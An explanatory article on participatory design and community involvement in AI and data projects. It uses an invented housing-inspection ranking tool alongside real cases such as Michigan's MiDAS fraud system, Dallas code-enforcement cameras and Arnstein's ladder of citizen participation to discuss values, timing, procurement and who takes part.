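# Building community values into AI and data projects from the start: participatory design, toolkits and law

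## What does it mean to build a community's values into an AI or data project?

Building a community's values into an AI or data project means finding out what matters to the people the system will affect, and using the answers to decide what it does, what data it uses and whether to build it at all. The work goes by several names. Participatory design, the oldest, is a tradition in which people help design the technology they will live or work with. Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying people's values and accounting for them throughout the technical work. Since about 2020, researchers have also used "participatory AI" for similar efforts in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples.

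In an invented example, a city's housing department has 3,000 open complaints about rented homes and enough inspectors to visit 60 homes a week. It buys a tool that scores every home from 0 to 100 based on past complaints, past inspection results and the age of the building. Each Monday, the inspectors start at the top of the resulting list. The backlog will take 50 weeks to clear in any order, so a family near the bottom waits most of a year. At least three of the choices that put the family there have little to do with programming.

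### Three choices in one ranking

Someone has to decide what counts as urgent. The easiest option is to train the tool to predict whether an inspector will record a serious violation of the housing code, since the department holds years of such records. San Jose, California, did much the same for its apartment buildings. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), by the researchers who built the San Jose model, reports that on past data the model could improve precision (the share of flagged buildings where the predicted problem turns out to exist) by 30% over the city's existing system of risk tiers, and that a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its accuracy. That gain is useful, but only for finding what the city already classes as serious. If the code in the invented city ranks a missing handrail above mould, a parent whose child has asthma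 may want the opposite order, and a more accurate model will only follow the code more closely.

Complaint data also depends on who complains. A district with few complaints about boilers may have working boilers, or it may have tenants who don't report faults. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to tell these apart. The first call about a fault shows that the fault exists. The number of further calls about it, divided by the time during which people could have made them, gives the rate at which people in that place report faults. Suppose ten boiler faults each stay open for 20 days after the first call and receive 40 further calls in total. That is 40 calls in 200 days, or 0.2 a day. If calls arrive at a steady rate, the average fault there waits 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days for its first report. With only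 13 further calls, the average wait would be about 15 days.

The threefold gap in that example is realistic. Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, even after the researchers accounted for the type of incident. In New York, the neighbourhoods that reported faster tended to have higher incomes, more college graduates, denser populations and a larger share of white residents. The New York reports were about street trees, and tenants may behave differently when the heating fails. Still, *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) had already warned of this kind of bias in predictive models trained on calls to 311, the city's general service line. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to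 building and housing complaints, whose counts measure people's capacity to file as well as the state of the buildings.

A city can correct for this by giving up some speed. Aldridge and colleagues designed programs that learn by trial and error to sort New York building complaints, earning a higher score for better decisions. They included even coverage of neighbourhoods in the score, which reduced speed by 4–7% in tests on historical and simulated complaints. Someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, because with 60 visits a week, moving one home up the list pushes another down.

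The third choice is who sees the ranking. If only inspectors see it, tenants cannot challenge a low score. If landlords see it, some will fix the boiler before the visit, and some may try to find out which tenant complained. If the list is public, home buyers and insurers can read it too.

Dallas, Texas, began testing AI cameras on its bulk-rubbish trucks in April 2026. TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026) reports, based on city records obtained by the broadcaster NBC 5, that the cameras flagged possible violations at more than 21,000 properties and that each property received a "blight score" from 1 to 4. One person who was given a 2 for chimney paint thought even a 1 was a little harsh. Residents asked who had defined blight. City Detect, which operates the cameras, configures the software to the city's requirements and says it has no say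 in how the city uses the data for enforcement, so that question is for the city to answer.

### Values, preferences, interests and rights

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples including friendship, clean air and morning tea. They distinguish values from facts. Temperature readings can establish that a bedroom is at 12 degrees, but they can't settle whether it is acceptable for the city to leave it that cold until next month.

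Values differ from preferences, interests and rights. A preference is what someone would choose from the available options. An interest is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not they have noticed it. A right is a claim that others must respect even when ignoring it would suit most people. For example, a tenant may prefer an evening inspection and have an interest in not breathing carbon monoxide from a boiler they believe is safe. They may also have a right not to lose their home for complaining, and hold as a value that nobody should go cold because they didn't know who to ring.

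The distinction matters because preferences are by far the easiest of the four to collect. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes the usual intuition that preferences depend on how people currently understand their options, while values are what they really care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but a poor substitute for it. The tenant who asks for an evening visit may mainly want to avoid losing a day's pay. If the department had recorded only the preference, it would have missed that a Saturday would work just as well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that work on aligning AI with people seldom deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and that both change with the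 context and who people are with.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that designers need more than a list of everyone's values, however complete. They also need a way to weigh one person's claims against another's, and a principle for deciding whose interests count, perhaps including those of people not yet born. For the housing department, the nearest equivalent is the next tenant, who will live with the same damp but hasn't filed a complaint.

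### Why a group's values are more than a sum

Collective values are what a group thinks matters in a system that affects it as a group, including the points on which its members disagree. A team can't find them by polling individuals and adding up the answers, and the inspection list shows one reason why. If 3,000 households are asked whose home the inspectors should visit first, most will name their own, so each home will get about one vote and the poll won't produce an order. A view about what makes a queue fair (worst homes first, longest wait first, children first) could settle the order, and people form such a view as members of a community that shares the inspectors.

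Another reason is that information about one person is also information about others. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) gives the fullest account, using an invented case. Police photograph the tattoo of Adam, a man in custody. A company uses the image to build software that recognises gang tattoos, and officers later detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right for Adam to refuse the photograph would probably protect Ben too. Suppose instead that Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, willingly posts the picture on a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it, hoping to help identify gang members. Adam has consented, and the use matches his purpose. Ben is still detained, and no right of Adam's over his own data would have prevented it.

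Viljoen calls the link between a person and the company that collects their data vertical, and the link between people who share some feature horizontal. Viljoen argues that privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical link, and gives a real example of how widely horizontal links can spread. About 270,000 people installed the app that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to gather Facebook data, and through their friends and family the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million people. Works reviewed in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) conclude that privacy is a collective good, because people who can't or don't protect their own data give away facts about everyone else.

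Viljoen is explicit that horizontal links also produce much of the social value of data, so they are not bad in themselves. In the invented city, complaints from one 1960s block help the tool find a failing boiler in a second 1960s block, where nobody has called to complain. Some tenants in the second block will be glad. Others, whose leases are informal, might have preferred that no official came to the door, but nobody asked them because the data came from tenants in the first block.

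A project can also harm a place or a group as a whole. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, trace growing legal recognition of this. One of their examples is a 2021 ruling on aerial surveillance in Baltimore, in which a US federal appeals court considered how the flights affected majority-Black neighbourhoods as communities, as well as individual residents. The Dallas cameras raise a similar worry about poorer neighbourhoods. Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, reported that they had led to almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations by 18 September 2026. The same day, Corning (2026), in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*, relayed NBC 5's finding that the citations fall disproportionately on homeowners who may be unable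 to afford the repairs. Fifty-seven citations is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, checking each citation for accuracy will not reveal it, because they could all be correct.

### Users, affected communities and representatives

The users of the inspection tool are the inspectors and the clerk who prints the list. The affected community is much larger and includes everyone whose life the system affects, whether or not they use it or chose it: tenants, landlords, neighbours who share a wall or a gas main, and people who have never filed a complaint. Friedman and colleagues similarly distinguish between direct and indirect stakeholders. The department is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, as distinct from the company that built it.

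Several thousand tenants can't all attend a meeting, so projects often work with representatives such as a tenants' union, a neighbourhood association or a legal aid office. Some of these groups represent tenants better than others, and a team that invites only the best-organised ones may meet the same residents who already ring 311.

Projects differ in how much power they give participants. In a consultation, the project team asks for participants' views but can ignore them, while shared decision power means that some decisions need participants' agreement. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein arranged such differences on a "ladder" of participation. Critics now use the term "participation-washing" for presenting a project as participatory when participants had no real influence.

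### From idea to retirement

A project like the inspection tool usually starts with a problem. Here, the housing director has a backlog and a vendor has a product. At this point the city could still hire four more inspectors or change the law on repairs instead of building anything. In the next step, problem formulation, a team decides what the system should predict or do, and for what purpose. One formulation is "Predict serious violations so as to visit the worst homes first." Another is "Find the homes where people are suffering and not calling," which leads to a different tool.

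The team then gathers data, deciding which records and years to use and what to do about homes that have no records. During design it writes requirements, which are specific conditions that someone can check, such as "no home without heating in winter waits more than two days". Programmers build the system, perhaps adapting a general-purpose model (an AI model built for many uses) to read the text of complaints. They test it on old records and, if the city is careful, in a field trial like San Jose's.

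The department then starts using the tool. Inspections produce new records, which feed the next version of the ranking. Homes that the tool ranks low get few visits and so few recorded faults, which can make them look safer than they are. Aldridge and colleagues describe this kind of gap in New York's records for historically underserved areas. Someone has to watch for such gaps and revise the tool. When the city eventually retires the system, it must decide what to do with the scores and how inspectors will choose which homes to visit.

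People outside the team can join at any of these stages. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) lists methods used at different points, including joint problem formulation, citizens' juries, developing a system together and auditing. Early involvement means taking part before the problem, the data and the decision to build are fixed.

### Where the idea came from

Participatory design grew out of researchers' projects with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. Computers were moving from routine factory and office tasks into skilled work, and the unions feared that the technology would replace workers or take the skill out of their jobs. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes the principles that emerged from these projects. Designers learn how people actually do their work while workers learn what the technology could do, and both treat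 the worker as a skilled person who should control the tool. The aim was openly political. Birhane and colleagues recount that one strand of the work spread knowledge about new technologies so that unions could bargain over them more effectively.

American companies took up participatory design in the same period for a different purpose. They involved office workers in designing office products to raise quality and save time and money, and Birhane and colleagues judge that this was very unlikely to empower the workers. The term "participatory design" has since been used for both aims.

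Community-based participatory research has separate roots, in education, social work and urban planning. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, dates its use in those fields to at least the 1970s. Young describes a strong commitment to shifting decisions to the people a project most directly affects, usually through long partnerships and small, custom-built systems. Young contrasts this with participatory design as many now practise it, which tends to focus on users and on improving a product whose premise is already settled. Another tradition, deliberative democracy, brings together a random cross-section of the public to discuss a question, as in a citizens' assembly.

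Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, combines analysis of the values at stake with studies of people and of the technology. Designers using it consider indirect stakeholders from the start.

AI researchers largely missed these earlier waves. When they began to need large numbers of outsiders, they needed them as labour. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped filter and check the roughly 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Around 2020, after well-documented failures in criminal justice, hiring and healthcare, researchers and civil society groups began to press for the older kind of participation. One project from that time built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training in the field. In February 2025,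 a symposium on participatory AI in Paris drew 250 people, and Young reports that the meaning of the term was still an open question there.

### Toolkits and impact assessments

Much of this experience now reaches project teams through toolkits, which are sets of questions, templates and procedures for involving people or assessing effects. A toolkit for the housing department might include a template for listing everyone a wrong score could hurt, a plan for a meeting with tenants, and a form for recording what the team changed afterwards. A toolkit is a regulatory toolkit if a public authority issues it or a team uses it to meet a legal duty.

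An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how, usually made before anyone uses the system. For the inspection tool, it would cover, for example, the risk that landlords retaliate against tenants, how likely that is in each district, and what the department will do about it. Some laws require assessments, and the European Union's data protection regulation provides for consulting affected people as part of them. Toolkits and assessments overlap, since many toolkits include an assessment template. But a team can write an assessment from records alone, and it can complete a toolkit's meetings and exercises without producing a document that a tenant could read.

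## Why does the timing of involvement matter?

Tenants in the invented city could join the inspection project before the department speaks to any vendor, or in its third year, when inspectors already use the ranking to choose which boilers to visit. The argument for involving them early has three premises: a project's most important choices come first, changing them later costs more, and teams grow attached to what they have built. If all three hold, people who join late can adjust details but have little say over what affects them most.

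### The choices that come first

Teams make many of these choices during problem formulation, when they turn a vague goal into something a model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019) argue in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the fairness of a project often depends as much on this step as on the finished model. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers hoped to improve the quality of these "leads".

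The team first defined a good lead as someone whom a particular dealer was likely to finance, so the task was to match people with dealers. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team had too little data. It turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. After the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly raised a person's chance of approval, the team changed the task to predicting who scored above 500. The models did little better than chance for scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

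Under the matching version, someone with a score of 480 had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them, but after the task changed to use a cut-off of 500, perhaps no dealer would ever see their name. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past decisions. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. The available data and the cost of buying more had much more influence on the outcome.

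*Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mismatch in tools already in use. When child welfare workers screen reports of abuse, they judge whether a child is in immediate danger, but the usual tool predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home in the long term. A caseworker could probably have spotted this mismatch from a one-sentence description of the tool.

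The first premise therefore looks sound, but early involvement has to continue for as long as the problem formulation keeps changing, which can be months. The car-finance team kept reformulating its problem after the project began. Borrowers consulted only at the start would have discussed the matching version but not the cut-off, which was proposed later.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. Before the housing department signs a contract, it can drop the inspection tool in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether landlords will punish tenants who complain. Three years later, the department may have plenty of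 evidence of retaliation, but it may also be bound by a contract, have retrained its staff and have no other way to choose which homes to visit.

People have the most influence over a technology early in its development, when they know the least about its effects. This is a reason to involve them early, but it also limits what they can contribute. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct after they discover a mistake.

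The table shows how the options for the inspection tool narrow. The entries for problem formulation follow *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), which identifies three main decisions at that step: the target, the inputs and the population the model covers.

| Stage | Choices still open | An objection the team can still meet | What dropping the project costs |
|---|---|---|---|
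| Idea | Whether to build or buy anything | "Hire four more inspectors instead" | Almost nothing |
| Problem formulation | What to predict, from which inputs, for which homes | "Mould matters more than handrails" | Some staff time |
| Data | Which records to use, and what to do about homes without any | "Nobody in our block rings 311" | Staff time and the price of the data |
| Design | Rules, cut-offs, deadlines, who sees the scores | "Don't tell landlords who complained" | The design work |
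| Building and testing | Thresholds, wording of letters, length of the trial | "It ranks our building wrongly" | Most of the budget |
| Use | Updates, human checks, appeals, suspension | "Stop sending the automatic letters" | The contract, new routines and redress for people already harmed |
| Retirement | What happens to the scores and records | "Delete them" | Nothing, since the tool is ending anyway |

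### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes the financial pressure behind it. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Work on the software began in 2011. The Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) records that the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible.

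According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied a logic tree (a fixed series of if-then rules), issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money. The rules produced a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers.

Some of the flags were also suspect. An earlier appeal dealt with the facts as the claimants alleged them, and a summary of it by Midpage, a legal research service, lists "income spreading" among the causes of false flags. Income spreading divides a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the rest. Income spreading assigns them $500 for every week, including the weeks for which they truthfully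 reported no pay.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who collected unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled Broe ineligible, and it later assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. It had sent its messages to an online account that Broe no longer checked because the benefits had ended. The agency seized Broe's tax refunds in May 2015, then reversed its decision that November and returned the money.

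Accounts differ on how many people the agency wrongly accused. Carr gives about 40,000, but according to the State of Michigan (2017), that was the number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing. There were about 50,000 cases. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of them, and staff had played some part in roughly 28,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the computer's decisions were wrong, which implies at least 18,600 false findings, not counting the cases staff had worked on. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

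People affected by these systems could plausibly have caught several of these failures if they had been involved early. People who had been unemployed could have warned the agency that claimants stop checking an account once the payments end, and that silence is weak evidence of fraud. Given a worked example, someone who had lost a job mid-quarter could have seen the flaw in income spreading. Claimants' lawyers could have questioned whether to automate fraud findings at all. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the manager whose team drafted the forms could not recall anyone discussing whether they gave claimants due process.

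Claimants couldn't have prevented some other failures. Government Technology reported signs that the agency had trouble converting data from its 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. To find that kind of error, engineers have to compare old records with new ones. State law also set the penalty at four times the overpayment, so the project team couldn't have lowered it.

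A bigger doubt is whether the agency would have listened. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once directed the agency and later ran its policy group, testified to recommending against the fraud decision trees, advice that "went unheeded". The court record doesn't show clearly when Geskey gave this advice or to which director. If a senior insider couldn't change the rules, a panel of claimants that could only give advice would probably have failed too.

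A simple check before launch might also have been enough. If staff had picked 50 of the computer's fraud findings at random and investigated each by hand, about 46 would have been wrong at a 93% error rate. MiDAS is therefore as good an argument for testing as for early involvement, although testing wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether a computer should make these findings.

### Do changes get costlier, and do teams get attached?

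The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Changing the software seems to have been far easier than reviewing 50,000 cases, returning money and fighting years of lawsuits. The car-finance team, whose system had not yet affected anyone, changed its target within months with little apparent difficulty. So the second premise holds mainly because harm builds up and organisations rearrange their work around a tool. A project can put off much of that difficulty by starting with a small trial and keeping its old procedure running.

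Early decisions can also go out of date. Tenants who put mould first during a mild, wet year may care more about heating after fuel prices double. The requirement they agreed at the start would then reflect their old priority, so the department needs a way to revisit that requirement.

Evidence for the third premise, attachment, is weaker. In September 2015 a federal labour official told the Michigan agency that a fraud finding required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make it. The agency's director replied that staff had found no such limit in the rules, even though the agency had already switched the feature off. The reply might reflect attachment, but Grant Bauserman had filed a class action against the agency two days earlier, which gave the director another reason not to concede. The car-finance company, by contrast, gave up its project once progress stalled.

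Officials may also want to protect their reputation, even before they have built anything they are attached to. Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong (2023) report in *Engaging civil society in designing public sector AI* that practitioners in Finland's public sector tended to avoid sharing information about planned services, for fear of losing citizens' trust. In a project on AI for education in Helsinki, technical experts came up with all the main ideas, and the people affected joined only at a late prototype. A team that hides its plans until they look finished will hear objections when it is least able to act on them.

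### Judging a system that does not exist

Asking tenants about a tool before it is built invites guesses, but how much they can usefully say depends on the question. They can judge a rule such as "if you don't return this form, we will treat it as fraud" without seeing any software. It is much harder to predict how landlords will react to a public list, or how far inspectors will defer to a score that contradicts what they see.

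Letting people try a demonstration is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes an American city that bought a translation system for a particular community and then found that it lacked the right dialect. A speaker of the dialect would have noticed within minutes of trying it. Asking that person two years earlier, when the city had only a general wish to translate more documents, might have achieved less. It therefore makes sense to ask people about purposes and rules at the start, let them try a prototype when there is one, and ask again after a trial has shown how everyone behaves.

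### Participation after launch

Some researchers think the emphasis on starting early is misplaced. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that people need lasting authority, because even highly participatory projects often end participation at launch and return control to whoever built or commissioned the system. The software keeps changing through new data, updated models and new places of use, and each change is a new decision. An early consultation can even make matters worse if it is used to justify later decisions that the community never saw.

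For example, tenants might agree in the first year that the inspection tool will only rank homes for repair. If the vendor adds a feature in the third year that estimates which tenants are likely to fall behind on rent, the tenants who agreed to the original use would have no right to object unless someone had given them one.

The most detailed proposal for continuous involvement comes from Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*. Their lifecycle has five phases, with citizens sharing decisions in each:

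- **Co-framing:** citizens and specialists define the problem together and list the risks.
- **Co-design:** they choose the data sources, the type of model and the interface.
- **Co-implementation:** citizens review data summaries and error reports while the team builds.
- **Co-deployment:** citizens test the system, and a charter assigns responsibility for any harm.
- **Co-maintenance:** a standing committee or citizens' assembly follows regular audits and can recommend updating, suspending or retiring the system.

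Communities would hold veto rights during the project, but the proposal is untested. It came from a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates. No lay citizens took part. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how a community veto would fit with an organisation's lines of accountability. One workshop participant thought monthly meetings would continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

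The OECD.AI piece also describes the difficulties of involving communities. Its author's team is working with partners in Malawi on a voice-based system for reporting crises, in which community councils are meant to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants there cost more than AI projects usually budget for. Councils also take time that an emergency may not allow, and they can collapse when a grant runs out.

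An early start may matter as much as lasting authority, because that authority is weaker and harder to get when involvement begins late. A committee that first meets after launch can veto an update, but it inherits the target, the data and the contract, and it can do nothing for people the system has already harmed. A department that still needs tenants' cooperation also has more reason to grant them a veto than one whose tool has been running for three years. If a project can afford only a few meetings, holding some of them early to settle who can stop the system later, and on what grounds, is probably the best use of the money.

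### When an agency buys a finished product

Most of the stages in the table apply to teams that build their own systems. When a city buys a finished product, the vendor has usually chosen the target and trained the model before any resident hears of it. For the buyer, involving residents early means doing so before staff write the request for proposals, the document in which the agency describes what it wants from vendors. Michigan was already seeking bids for MiDAS by 2011, at least two years before claimants encountered the system.

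Eslami and colleagues, who interviewed 19 city employees across the United States, note that an agency can begin assessing risks as soon as it has a possible use in mind, before it has found a vendor. Many of the cities worried about involving the public in purchases, partly because some have laws that restrict what they can share during a procurement. That is a reason to talk to residents before the procurement opens. The Situate AI Guidebook, which researchers are developing for public agencies, is meant to help them decide at this stage whether to go ahead with a tool.

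Residents' answers can become conditions of the purchase. A request for proposals could require that an employee read every file before a fraud finding, and that the agency be able to test the product on its own old cases and switch off any feature. Cities have less leverage without such terms. Interviewees told Eslami and colleagues that vendors refused to explain their systems, citing trade secrets. Long Beach, California, gives residents a larger role than commenting. In its LB Co-Lab programme, they identify a need in their neighbourhood, design a project, compare technologies and evaluate the vendors.

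Cities acquire some AI without a request for proposals. Employees use free chatbots, police departments have received predictive software as a donation, and vendors add AI features to products that a city bought years ago. Eslami and colleagues recommend that cities review every tool regardless of price and use contracts that require vendors to disclose new AI features and let the city decline them. When a feature arrives in an update, early involvement is possible only after the vendor discloses it and before it is switched on.

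## Who should take part, and how much should they decide?

A housing department that involves tenants before it buys an inspection tool still has to choose which tenants to invite and decide what happens when they disagree with the housing director. Researchers who write about such disagreements usually start from an article about American cities in the 1960s.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined citizen participation as citizen power and arranged it on eight rungs by how much citizens determine the outcome.

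| Rung | What participants can do | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Endorse a finished plan | Tenants sign a letter supporting the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct them | Tenants with mould take a class on airing rooms |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | Tenants get a leaflet about the scores |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Tenants fill in a survey |
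| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | Two tenants join a board of nine |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate decisions under agreed rules | The department and the tenants' union must agree on what counts as urgent |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes, or a veto | Tenants hold six of eleven seats on the board that sets the ranking rules |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A tenants' organisation manages the inspections and hires the programmers |

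Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 nonparticipation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power.

In New Haven, Connecticut, officials drafted a funding proposal and then told 300 residents that they were taking part in planning. The officials asked for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. Consultation went better in Denver. Planners there had assumed that people who used expensive local shops needed consumer education, but residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners agreed to create credit institutions instead, but the residents could not have insisted on the change if the planners had ignored them.

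Residents in Philadelphia threatened to protest against the city's 400-page application for funds unless they got time to review it. They then rewrote its section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff. The city also had to negotiate any disagreement with them before a plan could go to the city council.

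Later scales have fewer levels. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses five, from informing people to empowering them. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use four: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. They don't assume ownership is the right goal for every project, but Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that participation empowers people only on the top rungs. That seems right for a decision about whether to automate inspections, but tenants commenting on the wording of a letter don't seem to need a veto.

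### AI projects from informing to control

City algorithm registers mostly inform people. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which publish structured descriptions of the systems each city uses. Both also accept feedback, so they do slightly more than inform.

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better and use the choices to train the model. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) rate this as consultation because the company sets the goals, and the participants, usually contractors or online workers, can only rank the answers they are shown. They rate Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI one level higher, as inclusion. Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model and propose their own, then trained a model on the principles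 that had the most agreement. Participants had no say in whether to build the model or what other data to use, so this is probably placation on Arnstein's ladder.

Partnership is harder to find. The crisis-reporting system in Malawi that the OECD.AI opinion piece describes would qualify if its community councils get the authority the team intends to give them.

Masakhane, the community of more than 400 people behind the African-language translation project, comes close to citizen control. Birhane and colleagues report that members voted on meeting agendas, defined the research together and moved freely between roles. But the members controlled only their own project, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could take the resulting data and tools, profit from them and give little back.

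### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues built their framework from nine traditions, including participatory design and deliberative democracy. It covers four questions about a project: why it needs participation, what is up for discussion, who is involved, and what form their involvement takes. Each answer falls on a range from consulting participants to giving them ownership. The researchers searched computing and AI conference proceedings and found 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper against the framework and settled disagreements by discussion.

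All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Only eight let them comment on parts of the model itself, such as the features it used or where to set a cut-off, and eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 68 projects the team collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those teams did so only once. Three projects kept community members involved throughout.

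None of the 80 let participants rule out AI. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects their sample, since a project that participants had stopped would rarely produce a paper about designing an AI system. The sample is less likely to explain the other counts. In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and also found that most of it informed or consulted people. They add that many papers don't make clear how much power participants had.

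Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects looks more encouraging, but it includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such projects are. Communities led 39 of the 131, and only six were classed as public consultation. Even in this selected group, people took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects but in training the model in just 16.

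Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who mostly blamed a lack of time and money. Academics needed to publish quickly, and company researchers had to meet management's targets. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are less sure, because a token exercise can take up people's time and leave less room for a serious one.

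### What companies do

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 official guidance documents from 29 organisations, leaving out guidance written by companies. It found that 26 of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power.

The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for involving people, chosen by 58%, was to understand their needs. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system would affect. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public, so at most one in seven of the practitioners whose systems affected the public had involved it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved such people.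 Practitioners who expected a system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

Practitioners also brought outsiders in too late, mostly to test prototypes or usability. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with the people it would affect. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad press.

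The sample was mainly male and based in the UK. Most participants came from a paid survey platform that couldn't filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already favoured it, so the true gap may be wider. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, likewise found that participation was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide.

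### Choosing the participants

In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, project leaders chose who took part. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 37 AI projects. Researchers usually recruited the participants, mostly a system's users or the people who labelled its data, and often left out details of how they did it.

Who takes part can change the result. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, describes poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A city that asked only the people already using its new tool could likewise mistake their views for the public's.

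**Random selection** gives everyone on the list an equal chance of an invitation and stops officials from picking their friends. But it can miss a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 3,000 of the invented city's 300,000 households, or 1%, have an open complaint. A jury of 30 households drawn at random has a 74% chance of including none of them (0.99 to the power of 30). Drawing only from rented homes would help, although people who work nights may still decline.

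**Representative organisations** such as tenants' unions can keep track of past promises, answer to their members and hire experts. Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer involving representative groups to involving everyone, partly because it is more feasible. But such groups may speak mainly for their better-off members. A 1968 federal review of Model Cities found that the residents involved tended to be upwardly mobile working-class people, whose agreement was little evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the very poor thought.

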